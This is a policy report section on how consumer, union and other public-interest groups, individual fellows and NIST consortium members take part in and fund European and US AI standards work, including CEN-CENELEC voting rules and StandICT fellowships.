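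## What funded organisations can do in a European committee

A grant pays for an expert's time, but the standards body's rules determine what the expert can do. In CEN and CENELEC, the four Annex III organisations can enter any committee, propose text and put their objections on record. Only the 34 national standards bodies can vote, so the organisations must either persuade those bodies or influence a draft before the vote.

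### Observers and experts

A technical committee such as JTC 21 manages a programme of standards, decides when a draft is ready for ballot and has the final say on comments. Its members are the national standards bodies, which may each send three delegates to a meeting. An Annex III organisation normally sends one observer, who can submit technical contributions but has no vote. Working groups write the drafts, and there the organisation's representative has the same rights as every other expert. Under the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), even the experts whom national bodies appoint to these groups serve in a personal capacity.

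According to CEN-CENELEC's *The concept of Cooperation with European Organizations and other stakeholders* (2021), European associations that don't meet the Annex III criteria must apply for liaison status with each committee they want to join, whereas Annex III organisations may join any committee and its working groups without restriction. An applicant needs members in at least four CEN or CENELEC countries, and the committee's national members must want its help. A liaison organisation may also send observers and experts, but it cannot file an Opinion, and the status brings no operating grant. A European federation of AI safety researchers could in principle enter JTC 21 this way if it found its own money.

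Access costs much less than staff. In 2022 a partner organisation paid at most 14,820 euros a year for full access to both CEN and CENELEC, about a ninth of what ECOS spent on each full-time post in 2024. But the Technical Board, which oversees the standards programme, can withdraw an organisation from a committee if it clearly isn't contributing. An organisation can also appeal only against decisions on the work of committees to which it has contributed. An organisation that runs out of money for experts can therefore lose some of its rights.

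### Comments and the Opinion

Annex III organisations can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, which lasts 12 weeks, and again during the formal vote, which lasts eight. The enquiry is a much better opportunity, because the committee must decide how to handle each comment and can still change the text. At the formal vote, national bodies can only approve, disapprove or abstain, and the text normally undergoes no technical changes between the vote and publication, according to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*. CEN and CENELEC keep late comments for the next review of the standard, which may be five years away.

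Only the Annex III organisations have the additional right to submit an Opinion on a draft. The boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to this right in November 2016, according to CENELEC. ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have been able to use it since 1 January 2017, and SBS since September 2024. The organisation fills in a form stating its view of the draft, how it took part in the work and which comments it has already sent. Under the procedure in CEN's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization*, everyone entitled to vote can read the Opinion while the ballot is open, and CEN later attaches it to the results. The Opinion doesn't count towards the outcome. The committee must consider it and decide on a response, but for a formal vote it usually does this at its next meeting, after the national bodies have voted.

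At a CEN and CENELEC event for committee officers in January 2026, ETUC staff said that the Opinion was "nice to have" but had "limited teeth", and that ETUC rarely used it. CEN and CENELEC argued at the same event that the Opinion makes the organisations' views more visible and the ballot more transparent.

While a draft is out for ballot, the rules bar members from discussing it at official meetings or circulating their positions through the official IT systems. The Opinion therefore gives a trade union an official way to reach every voter, which no company has. This could matter to a small national body that has no expert on the subject and would otherwise vote without hearing any objection.

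An Opinion will matter less where a national committee has already debated the draft and settled its position. CEN received 57 Opinions in 2025, of which 38 were favourable, 15 were unfavourable and four were abstentions. Each organisation therefore submitted fewer than four unfavourable Opinions on average. The figures don't show whether any of the Opinions changed a vote or a text. ETUC's verdict seems right for the formal vote, when an objection can only persuade a national body to reject the whole draft. An unfavourable Opinion is more useful at the enquiry stage, because it can draw attention to comments that the committee still has time to accept.

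### Counting the votes

CEN approves a European standard if at least 55% of the national bodies that vote are in favour and their countries contain at least 65% of the population of the countries voting. Abstentions don't count. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of a fixed set of country weights. Each JTC 21 project follows the rules of whichever organisation leads it.

CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice on standards that the Commission has requested, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). They added the second count because an amendment to the standardisation Regulation reserved decisions on these standards for the EEA bodies from July 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). A draft that passes the EEA count is adopted even if it fails the count of all members.

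Under CEN's *Voting policy*, a draft that fails only the EEA count becomes "pending". The technical committee discusses it within two weeks and advises the Technical Board. If the delegates there cannot agree, the EEA members decide by another weighted vote. A draft that fails both counts goes no further.

Suppose ETUC wants to stop a requested standard under CEN's rules, and all 34 bodies vote. The 29 EEA countries have about 456 million people, so the opponents need more than 35% of that, or about 160 million. Using the population figures in the internal regulations, four possible coalitions would have these results:

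| National bodies voting against | Share of EEA population | Share of all members' population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France | 33.3% | 24.2% | Adopted |
| Germany, France, United Kingdom | 33.3% | 35.2% | Adopted |
| Germany, France, Netherlands | 37.3% | 27.1% | Pending |
| Germany, France, Italy, Netherlands | 50.2% | 36.4% | Rejected |

ETUC would need at least three national bodies to vote against the draft to hold it up, and at least four to defeat it. The British vote cannot hold up a draft, because the United Kingdom is outside the EEA, but it can help to defeat one. If the United Kingdom joined Germany, France and the Netherlands, the opponents would have 38.1% of all members' population, and the draft would fail both counts. Abstentions can reduce the number of opponents needed. If Spain abstained, Germany and France would have 37.3% of the remaining EEA population,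 enough to hold up the draft on their own. A coalition of small countries would have to rely on the number of bodies opposed rather than their population, and would need 14 of the 29 EEA bodies.

A funded group would need the support of 16 EEA bodies to get a draft adopted against opposition. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland together have 64.97% of the EEA population, just short of the threshold, so they would need 11 more bodies to pass the tests on both population and number of bodies. Under CENELEC's weights, a group would need four bodies to block a draft and 15 to pass one.

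ETUC has said that it does not have 34 experts, one for each member. This shortage is therefore a more serious problem when ETUC supports a draft than when it opposes one, because it could block a draft by concentrating on a few large countries. Even there, each national body adopts a position that is supposed to take account of all affected interests, so ETUC would have to persuade a committee rather than one sympathetic delegate. Corporate Europe Observatory found that corporations made up more than half of the French and Dutch AI committees. A national body that votes against a draft must also give its reasons, so ETUC's affiliates in that country need a technical argument that the committee will accept.

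Blocking a draft doesn't improve it, so a possible blocking coalition is mainly useful because it gives the committee a reason to compromise before the vote. This works best at the enquiry, where the national bodies vote under the same thresholds as in the formal vote. If the enquiry vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes, it may skip the formal vote. The enquiry matters even more for the AI standards, because CEN and CENELEC have adopted a shortened procedure for them.

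### Why the working groups matter most

An expert in a working group can propose a sentence and defend it the same afternoon. Once the draft leaves the group, changing that sentence takes a successful comment or a coalition of national bodies. The working group usually also helps resolve the comments after the enquiry, so its experts have a second chance to shape the text.

The definition of consensus also helps them, because it requires the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues by "any important part of the concerned interests". ETUC can reasonably claim to be such a part when a draft affects workers. If it maintains its objection when the draft reaches the technical committee, the chair has to look for a compromise. The national members can still decide by majority after recording the opposition, so ETUC doesn't have a veto. But a chair with a deadline may well prefer to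 change a clause, and an expert who has taken part from the start is better placed to suggest wording that others can accept.

This work takes far more paid time than filing an Opinion. Each of JTC 21's five working groups has smaller task groups and can hold a couple of meetings a week. In its 2024 paper with BEUC, ANEC estimated that an organisation would easily need three full-time AI experts to follow the AI Act standards alone. At ECOS's 2024 cost per post, three experts would cost about 400,000 euros a year, more than a quarter of the average EU grant to an Annex III organisation.

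This work is also hard to spread among volunteers. Copyright and confidentiality rules prevent experts from circulating working drafts outside the committee, so a consumer group cannot send a difficult clause to a university laboratory for advice. Its expert can ask outsiders specific questions, but anyone who needs to see the text has to join the committee's work. With a subject as technical as AI, it is therefore especially important to pay people who already understand it.

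### How ETSI, ISO and IEC differ

ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation, covers telecommunications and other digital technology. The Annex III organisations are full voting members there. According to ETSI (2025), they pay a reduced fee of 2,100 euros and can propose projects and stand for any official post, including committee chair. They also jointly nominate an advocate who has a seat on ETSI's board.

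On paper this is much more than CEN and CENELEC offer. Yet Volpato and Eliantonio (2024), drawing on ETSI's rules and on interviews in 2020 and 2023, found in *The participation of civil society in ETSI* that the four organisations had only limited opportunities to take part effectively. They concluded that ETSI's reform of June 2023 had dealt with some of the problems. One difficulty is the size of the membership. In 2021 ETSI had 948 members, including 380 manufacturers, and a company could join through entities in several countries, so four votes will rarely decide anything. BEUC also points out that national bodies decide whether to adopt a European standard at ETSI too, and that only those from the EEA do so when the Commission has requested it. The four organisations therefore have no vote in the final decision on the standards with the most legal force.

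Annex III organisations can do the least in ISO and IEC. Each committee's national members vote on whether to grant an organisation liaison status. ECOS reports that this vote has no deadline, so an applicant can miss important rounds of comments while it waits. European national bodies sometimes abstain instead of voting yes. Successful applicants can comment on drafts but cannot vote, and they have no right of Opinion. By January 2025, ECOS and SBS each had 38 liaisons with ISO committees, and ANEC had 25. ETUC had 14 with ISO and none with IEC.

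These rules matter in Europe because European bodies adopt many international texts. As of June 2023, 34.4% of CEN's standards originated in ISO and 74.4% of CENELEC's in IEC. When an ISO text arrives in a European committee, the Annex III organisations regain their usual rights, but the international participants have already reached a consensus that few will want to reopen. Sometimes the Technical Board adopts an international standard directly, which leaves even less room for influence. BEUC adds that the organisations often cannot obtain the ISO or IEC text and so cannot judge whether it is suitable.

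Whether a European committee adopts an international standard or writes its own affects who can take part in the drafting. JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which moved much of the drafting into a working group that the Annex III organisations could join automatically. An organisation without a liaison to SC 42 may achieve more by arguing for a European text than through any comment on an international one.

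### BEUC's scrutiny board

The funded organisations have sought more power within the present system. In proposals for a governance review of CEN and CENELEC (ECOS, 2022), they asked for "Associate Membership" to set them apart from ordinary partner organisations. ANEC and BEUC's January 2024 proposal for a "Standardisation Governance Act" went further. It would let the Annex III organisations chair any technical body, and appeal at any stage of drafting or against the adoption of a standard from elsewhere. It would also give them an automatic seat at ISO or IEC if CEN and CENELEC handed requested work to either body.

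The most distinctive part of the proposal is a Standardisation Scrutiny Board within the Commission, which would replace the HAS consultants. It would have a wider range of expertise, publish its assessments and examine how the committee had produced the draft. It could give a negative assessment solely because one company had too much influence on the discussions. It would also take account of any appeals by Annex III organisations.

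A consumer group that had lost the argument in a committee could then make its case to a public body, without needing 16 national standards bodies on its side. But the Commission can already refuse to cite a standard, so the board would add expertise and openness to an existing power. The board would also act late in the process. Only 27.58% of the consultants' assessments between 2016 and 2020 were positive, and BEUC acknowledges that the resulting corrections cause delay. A board that also rejected drafts because of how a committee had worked could cause more delay, unless committees improved their conduct to avoid rejection. The board would need to know who employs the experts, which CEN and CENELEC do not disclose. Because it would belong to the Commission, it would help the funded organisations least when they disagreed with the Commission.

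The proposal would also let the Commission name further civil society organisations in each standardisation request and give them direct, free access to the work if they contribute actively. For a request on AI, these could include groups working on fundamental rights or AI safety. Annex III does not include such groups, and the Commission's October 2026 proposal does not appear to add them. But BEUC's call for guaranteed EU funding concerns the Annex III organisations, so the additional groups would probably have to fund their experts from other sources.

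## Fellowships and project grants for individual experts

Experts outside the four Annex III organisations can get money for standards work in Europe mainly through StandICT, an EU programme that has awarded small fellowships to individuals since 2018. Foundations and the European Commission also fund specific work through project grants. Applicants don't need a mandate from national organisations in 18 countries, so an AI researcher or human rights lawyer who can't get an operating grant can apply. However, the funding usually lasts for months, while a standard takes years to develop.

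### From application to payment

StandICT supports work on standards for information and communication technology, from digital identity to quantum networks. Trust-IT, an Italian company, coordinates the programme, and Dublin City University handles the money. StandICT.eu's *Guidelines for Applicants to Fellowship* (2024) contain the rules for the third edition, which awarded fellowships from 2023 to 2025. Applicants had to live in the EU or in a country associated with its research programme, and could work for a company, a university, a public body or a non-profit organisation. They could not have other funding for the same activity. Newcomers to standards work could apply, and the programme offered to pair them with experienced fellows.

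A long-term fellowship was worth up to 10,000 euros and lasted up to six months. Smaller grants paid up to 5,000 euros for three months' work or 3,000 euros for taking part in an event, and one person could receive at most 60,000 euros over the edition. Fellows could charge for their time, at up to 450 euros a day, and for travel, registration and the membership fees of standards bodies. A researcher could therefore use the grant to join a national standards body and, through that body, JTC 21.

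Each call stayed open for 60 days. Three outside evaluators scored every eligible proposal from 1 to 10. The soundness of the proposal and its likely impact on standards counted for 30% of the score, technical excellence and relevance for 30%, and the applicant's experience and the cost for 20% each. A fourth evaluator checked the result, and applicants normally heard about 35 days after the call closed. Muscella, Marill and colleagues (2024) report in *Following the Fellows* that the lowest successful score in the second call was 7.96. Applicants had to explain how their work would affect European interests, but none of the four criteria covered whom they represented or who their clients were.

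The grant is a lump sum, so fellows submit no timesheets or invoices. Long-term fellows report after three months and at the end, and the others report once. Dublin City University normally pays at the end, after the programme has validated the results against the plan in the application. To be paid earlier, a fellow must link the request to a milestone and provide evidence, such as proof of travel expenses. The paperwork is light by EU standards, but a small charity may struggle to advance several months of an expert's pay.

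### What a fellowship pays for

The third edition of StandICT.eu planned to spend 2,925,000 euros on more than 400 experts, through nine calls over 36 months, according to *Empowering European ICT standardisation*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. That would have been about 7,300 euros each. StandICT.eu made 342 awards from 961 applications and spent almost the whole budget, so the average award was about 8,550 euros. At 450 euros a day, this pays for 19 days of work if the fellow spends nothing on travel or fees. The largest award pays for 22 days, which is less than one day a week for six months.

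Contributing to a European standard can take far more time than an average StandICT award covers. About three years passed between the Commission's first request for AI standards and the publication of EN 18286, the quality management standard. An expert who worked on it one day a week, for 46 weeks a year, would have spent 138 days on it. At StandICT's rate, those days would have cost 62,100 euros, which is more than seven average awards and slightly more than one person could receive. One day a week is a modest assumption, since ETUC describes the work as a full-time job.

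Companies spend far more on standards work than StandICT did. The European Commission's *REFIT Scoreboard* includes an estimate by the European standards organisations that industry experts spend more than 900 million euros a year on it. That figure covers every industry and every level, from national committees to ISO, whereas StandICT spent a little under one million euros a year on digital technology alone.

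A fellowship is therefore a subsidy for someone whose main income comes from elsewhere. It suits a professor who has a university salary but no travel budget, or a consultant who would like to attend anyway. It is much less useful to a charity with no expert on staff, because the grant would cover about a sixth of a full-time expert's working days over six months.

Fellows can apply again, and many do, but there are gaps between editions of the programme. Fellows from the last call of the third edition had to finish by 4 November 2025. The first call of the next edition closed on 16 January 2026, and the programme began monitoring its fellowships in March, according to StandICT.eu's *Open Call 1*. During this gap, JTC 21 held its Copenhagen plenary, and the public enquiry on the quality management standard closed on 22 January. Under the earlier rules, fellows could count work from the day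 they created their application, but anyone who relied on this would have worked for weeks without knowing whether they would be funded.

### Who receives the money

AI was the most common subject in the third edition, with 66 of the 342 awards. If these were of average size, they totalled about 564,000 euros. At ECOS's 2024 cost per post, that would have paid for fewer than one and a half posts for three years.

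Across all subjects, small and medium-sized firms received 109 awards, academia 99, and IT consultancies and developers 85. StandICT.eu counts awards rather than people, and some AI experts received several. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence*, a directory of standards and fellows, shows how they describe themselves and which calls funded them. At least eight people working on AI received three or more awards:

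| Fellow | Affiliation | Awards | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrico Panai | Sardus France | 5 | Ethics, trustworthiness, sustainability |
| Francisco Medeiros-Filho | FM Tech Consult | 5 | Cybersecurity |
| Lauriane Aufrant | Inria | 4 | Language technology, coordination |
| Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi | DEXAI and a university consortium | 4 | Trustworthiness |
| James Davenport | University of Bath | 3 | Cybersecurity, accuracy |
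| Anita Prinzie | Omina Technologies | 3 | Risk management, trustworthiness |
| Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug | neurocat | 3 | Cybersecurity |
| Alessio Tartaro | University of Sassari | 3 | Competences of AI ethicists, children's rights |

Together they received 30 awards, which would be 45% of the AI total if StandICT filed all of them under AI. Repeat awards give a committee some continuity, since five average awards pay for about 95 days, enough for an expert to stay with a draft for two years or more. This repeat funding also leaves less money for newcomers. *Following the Fellows* (Muscella, Marill and colleagues, 2023) reported that newcomers made up only 30% of fellows in the first call of 2023.

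Four of the eight list a private firm as their affiliation. StandICT's public profiles don't show what these firms sell or to whom, so an outsider cannot tell which of them are interested companies. According to StandICT.eu, one fellow in the current edition directs an AI testing laboratory and contributes to a JTC 21 group that writes harmonised standards. Such people may be excellent experts, and a committee that writes test requirements needs somebody who has run tests. But the grant makes them independent only for the days it pays for, and an interested employer may be paying for the rest.

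Few fellows represent consumers or other public-interest groups. A representative of the German standards body's consumer council received four awards, but only one of his projects was about AI. The others concerned blockchain and digital currencies. The programme's stated aim is to strengthen Europe's position in global standardisation, and it never set out to reduce the industry majority. A small European software firm serves that aim as well as a consumer group does.

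### What fellows did, and what the impact reports measure

Muscella and colleagues include an account by Jurriaan Parie from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias. Parie was new to standardisation and used his fellowship to attend four JTC 21 working groups and the Dutch national committee. He argued that a standard cannot settle conflicts over fundamental rights in advance, such as whether a variable in a risk-profiling system stands in for ethnicity, but can require a procedure for settling them. He proposed using panels of stakeholders and presented the idea in a ten-minute talk at the Dublin plenary in February 2024. He also recruited four more experts to take part in the working groups for Algorithm Audit until the end of that year.

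Some evidence suggests that the committee moved in this direction. Anita Prinzie, another fellow, later described the draft standard on risk management as requiring consultation with people a system may affect, or with proxies such as civil society organisations. Her account in the StandICT.eu directory doesn't mention panels or Parie. Other participants probably wanted consultation too, so his influence is impossible to determine. The recruits may have been the better return on the money, since a grant of at most 10,000 euros helped bring in a team of five.

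Lauriane Aufrant of Inria, the French national institute for computer science, worked on the programme of standards as a whole. She found gaps that would leave some AI providers with no standard to follow. For example, there were evaluation metrics for systems that classify things but none for systems that sort data into clusters. On her initiative, JTC 21 created a "Technical Coherence Forum" to investigate such inconsistencies. She also reported plans for a project on evaluating computer vision, and JTC 21 now has a draft on that subject, prEN 18281. Her contribution is easier to trace than Parie's because it produced a new group. But she already headed the French delegation and convened an international working group on language technology, so she might have done much of this without the fellowship.

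A few fellows report work on particular clauses. According to StandICT.eu, Luca Nannini of Piccadilly Labs proposed changes to the clauses on transparency and human oversight in the draft trustworthiness standard, to bring them closer to the AI Act. He also prepared documents matching draft standards to the Act's articles. His second award paid for editing part of the same standard.

All of these accounts come from the fellows themselves. StandICT asks them on a form whether their project involved or led to a proposal for a new or revised standard, whether it produced "specific deliverables", and how it affects small firms and society. It then publishes the answers in an impact report for each call. According to the foreword of the first report, its main purpose is to "display the work carried out by our fellows". Because payment depends on validated results, fellows also have a reason to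 describe their results generously.

The form leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Panai said yes when asked about proposals for standards and listed four projects, but he said he had no deliverables yet because the fellowship was still in progress. Both answers were fair, since a six-month fellowship rarely covers more than a fraction of a project. Parie counted the team he recruited and an online collection of cases as deliverables. For the whole edition, StandICT.eu claims 243 contributions to new standards, 84 to revisions and 47 new working groups. The first two figures total 327, close to the number of awards, which suggests that they mostly count the fellows who answered yes. They cannot show whether a committee accepted a fellow's wording.

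The reports also have no comparison group. Chairs and convenors received 82 of the 342 awards, and many of them would presumably have attended without a grant. To estimate the grants' effect, StandICT could use the scores it already has to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off, and check two years later which of them were still active and whose comments had reached a published text. For JTC 21, it would need access to comments on drafts, which CEN and CENELEC keep confidential.

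### The current edition

The fourth edition has 4.2 million euros, six calls and a target of more than 300 experts, according to CORDIS's *Steps to unify Europe's digital future*. Awards have hardly grown, and the first two calls made 153 of them, averaging about 8,700 euros. At that rate, the six calls would make around 460 awards and use nearly all the money. The budget works out to about 14,000 euros per expert at the target number, so the target probably assumes that many people will receive more than one award.

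StandICT.eu's *Open Calls fellowship programme* keeps the maximum for a long-term fellowship at 10,000 euros, but allows it to last nine months instead of six and lowers the limit per person to 50,000 euros. If the daily rate is unchanged, the largest long-term fellowship now pays for little more than half a day a week. A new type of grant pays up to 50,000 euros for holding international standards meetings in Europe, which would spare European experts some of the travel. According to StandICT.eu's *External Pool of Evaluators*, evaluators cannot apply for fellowships while they serve. This is sensible because the programme recruits them from people recently active in the same committees.

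The programme has also given AI a higher priority. The second call, from February to April 2026, concentrated on JTC 21 and the standards for high-risk AI. *Open Call 2*, from StandICT.eu, reports that the call made 34 awards on AI, more than half as many as the third edition made in nine calls. Newcomers received 49% of all awards in the call, the highest share so far. The cut-off score fell to 7.04 and 55% of applicants succeeded, so the programme may be starting to run short of strong applicants. Associations received only one of the 78 awards.

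StandICT was late to emphasise AI. When the Commission issued its first request for AI standards in 2023, StandICT was particularly encouraging applications on the metaverse and digital product passports. It treated proposals on other subjects equally, so AI experts were not at a disadvantage in the scoring. But it held its call on AI standards ten months after the original deadline for the requested standards, when the first of them had already been through public enquiry.

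### Foundation money and ANEC's AI experts

ANEC, the consumer organisation, has relied on private foundations for much of its work on AI. The European AI & Society Fund, through which several foundations jointly support civil society work on AI, helped it recruit an expert when JTC 21 was starting. The expert represented ANEC while the committee was being set up and during its first phase of work, according to the fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*. ANEC already had the right to attend, and the grant gave it someone to send while the committee was still deciding what to work on.

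The Mercator Foundation then paid for a joint project by ANEC and BEUC from 2022 to 2024, which encouraged other civil society groups to take part. According to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*, the AI & Society Fund also financed ANEC's AI and consumers task force, which has nine experts from Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They first met in Brussels on 28 and 29 April 2025, where they received training in AI standardisation and talked to staff of the Commission's AI Office and of CEN and CENELEC. ANEC planned for them to follow JTC 21 at national and European level throughout the year.

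The task force also gives ANEC a route to the national bodies that cast the votes. Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands have about 46% of the EEA's population, and under CEN's rules their national bodies could hold up a requested standard if all four opposed it. One or two consumer experts per country will rarely persuade a national committee to oppose a standard, but they can raise the same point in eight committees, which ANEC's Brussels staff could not do alone.

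ANEC received a further grant to train civil society groups in October 2025. The project included a checklist for judging, during public enquiries, whether a draft standard protects fundamental rights. A checklist can help an organisation that has a lawyer but no AI engineer. The training took place in time for the quality management enquiry.

Foundation grants don't have to follow the EU's categories or its work programme, and a foundation can act early, as ANEC's first expert shows. But the grants are small and uncertain. The European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* (2024) lists a renewal grant of 59,032 euros to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and adds that the fund could not extend support to all its grantees. That grant would cover less than half the annual cost of one ECOS post. Standards work finds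 it particularly hard to compete for such money, because a changed clause in a confidential draft is hard to put in an annual report. Participants in a panel described in the European AI & Society Fund's *Supporting Technical Expertise to Protect Digital Rights* observed that the results of standards work are not always visible, which makes it less attractive to funders.

### Commission grants to the standards bodies

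The Commission also funds CEN and CENELEC directly through action grants for defined tasks. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, these grants usually pay for developing particular standards, secretariats or communication. They can also pay for hiring outside experts to fill gaps "in technical expertise or the inclusiveness of the standardisation process". CEN and CENELEC have received several grants for the AI Act standards, though the Commission doesn't say how much of the money went to such experts.

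This type of grant is potentially the most flexible public funding available. An expert hired under it does not need a mandate or a successful fellowship application, and the contract could last as long as the work on the standard. JTC 21 could use it to bring in a specialist in discrimination law or in testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, without any change to the Regulation.

The drawback is that the standards bodies hold the money, so they would have to recognise that an interest was missing and then choose somebody to represent it, possibly somebody who would slow the committee down. Committees notice gaps in engineering knowledge more easily, so the grants are more likely to correct a lack of engineers than a lack of consumer representatives, unless the Commission reserves part of the money for inclusiveness and publishes how the standards bodies spend it.

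CYBERSTAND.eu, a related scheme for cybersecurity standards, also gives successful applicants contracts. Under its *Guidelines for Applicants to Service*, outside evaluators rank proposals in six rounds. StandICT fellows largely choose their own projects, whereas a contract lets the funder specify the work. This helps if the funder knows what a committee lacks, but it leaves the expert less freedom to raise an unwelcome point.

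### Fellowships at the IETF

Fellowships have a longer history at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic technical standards. In the 2000s the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, began paying for technologists from developing countries to attend IETF meetings, and paired them with experienced participants. StandICT has also supported IETF work, with 15 awards in its third edition.

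A small grant goes further at the IETF than in JTC 21 because anyone can join an IETF working group's mailing list for free, without going through a national delegation, and the groups confirm their decisions on these lists. A fellow who has attended one meeting and met the people involved can keep participating from home. Human rights specialists have used this openness. In 2017 Niels ten Oever, then at the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, and Corinne Cath published *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* through the IETF's sister research body. It gives engineers questions to ask about a protocol's effect on rights, though they are not obliged to use them.

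The number of fellows who attend a meeting is as weak a measure at the IETF as at StandICT. But the IETF publishes its mailing lists, successive drafts and authors' names, so an evaluator could find out how many fellows were still writing drafts five years later and which of their proposals survived. Nobody outside JTC 21 could trace a StandICT fellow's work in this way.

### Expertise without a mandate

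StandICT took about three months from opening a call to announcing the results, far less than it would take to add a category to Annex III. Its evaluators also judge whether the applicant knows the subject, which the Annex III criteria barely cover. This is a considerable advantage for a field like AI safety, which has many researchers and few membership organisations.

However, a fellow has no constituency to consult or answer to. When ETUC objects to a clause, it speaks for workers and its sustained opposition can prevent consensus, whereas a fellow who makes the same objection offers one expert's opinion. Working groups treat all experts as individuals, so the difference matters little in technical debates. It matters more when a group must decide how much risk the public should bear, because a fellow has no better claim to speak for the public than a company's engineer does.

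Fellows have one advantage over the staff of an Annex III organisation, which is that they normally enter through a national body and can help to decide its vote. Aufrant led the delegation of one of the largest countries. A consumer or union organisation that found sympathetic fellows in several national committees would gain allies where it most needs them. StandICT's public profiles make such people easy to identify.

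Short grants also affect which work experts choose. A long-term fellow has to show results within nine months at most, which favours drafting a clause or convening a group over opposing a bad requirement for three years. The funder's priorities have a similar effect. StandICT asks how a project serves European interests, and Aufrant called for more funding for experts who "are not tied to non-EU interests". Such funding would reduce the influence of American and Chinese companies, but an expert from a European AI company would qualify as easily as one from a consumer group.

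## The NIST AI Consortium and public-interest participation in the United States

The NIST AI Consortium is the main way for outside organisations to work with the US government on AI measurement. Its members help to develop methods that may later become American or international standards. Unlike StandICT, it doesn't admit individuals or pay participants, so non-profits must find their own money to take part. In the 1970s, however, Congress let a federal agency pay consumer groups to take part in its rule-making, and California still runs a similar programme.

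### Joining the consortium

An organisation applies by sending NIST a letter of interest through an online form that should take about five minutes. It describes the role it would play, its expertise, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would bring. NIST screens the applicants and accepts those with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. NIST says it will probably review new applications twice a year. Foreign organisations may apply. The procedure does not require a balance between companies and other interests.

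A successful applicant signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that federal laboratories use for joint research. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, explain that the contract must name everyone who takes part for the organisation, including informal or temporary helpers and people who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or other members. New staff can't start until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them. A small charity therefore can't ask a university researcher to review a consortium document at short notice. Individuals can't join in their own right, so an independent researcher needs a member willing to add them to its contract.

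*Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (NIST, 2023), the notice that launched the consortium, sets no membership fee. NIST instead expects members to contribute technical expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure or meeting space. The abstract of the notice that renamed the consortium (NIST, 2026) also lists only expertise, products, data and models as contributions. NIST gives the contract template only to qualifying applicants, so outsiders cannot rule out a fee in the contract itself.

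NIST doesn't pay members of its AI Consortium for taking part. The federal law on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which the 2023 notice cites as its authority, allows a laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities to its non-federal partners, but not money. NIST could still support a non-profit through a separate grant. Without one, the non-profit has to pay for its experts' time. At ECOS's 2024 cost per post, one expert working one day a week would cost about 27,000 euros a year.

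### The change of scope in 2026

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, following President Biden's executive order on AI. NIST received more than 600 letters of interest in 75 days. The consortium had over 200 members by February 2024 and later more than 280, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to use the consortium to promote the development of AI. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium as well and invited new members. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

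The new consortium has six task groups:

| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft | Prepares a draft standard on how to test whether an AI system meets its requirements |
| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | Develops tools for NIST's programme on the risks and impacts of AI |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation |
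| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations | Works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks |
| AI Documentation Cards | Writes templates for documenting datasets, models, AI systems and tests |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Shares methods for measuring risks in these fields; restarted from the first phase |

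NIST's 2023 notice listed 17 areas of expertise that it sought from members. By October 2026 the application page listed 11. NIST had dropped AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), human-AI interaction and socio-technical methods. It had added security vulnerabilities, which may cover some red-teaming. A civil rights group that studies discrimination by hiring software would have fitted the old list easily, but now it would have to present itself as an expert in governance or testing.

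AI safety researchers are better placed than the list suggests, because three of the task groups deal directly with evaluation methods, risk assessment, or chemical and biological security, all of which are central to their work. However, the consortium's stated purpose is now innovation and adoption, and NIST may change its activities as government priorities change.

The application page now also refers to "super intelligence" instead of AI because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term, and that some have not done so. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" for systems that surpass human abilities, which would exclude almost everything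 the six groups were set up to study. NIST seems to have changed only the term, since the page still asks for ordinary expertise such as psychometrics and data documentation.

NIST expected the consortium's work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026. Only members can see the complete list of its activities, with their goals and outcomes.

### The first phase

The first consortium had a substantial number of members from outside industry. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, a collection of members' statements, includes METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities, as well as the Center for AI Safety and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit, described the consortium as a forum connecting the leaders, developers and users of AI tools. Most statements express support for the consortium's aims. Civic Hacker, a small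 company, gave more detail, saying it was contributing staff, software, prototypes and memos.

Members first met in person in December 2024, when they reviewed their work and planned further cooperation. When NIST relaunched the consortium, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST had promised in 2023 that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

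There is therefore no public evidence that a civil-society member changed any NIST document through the first consortium. Members may have influenced drafts in private, and NIST staff may have learned a great deal from them. But a foundation deciding whether to pay for a seat has no results to judge by, and NIST has given the public no way to compare the influence of members such as METR and Amazon.

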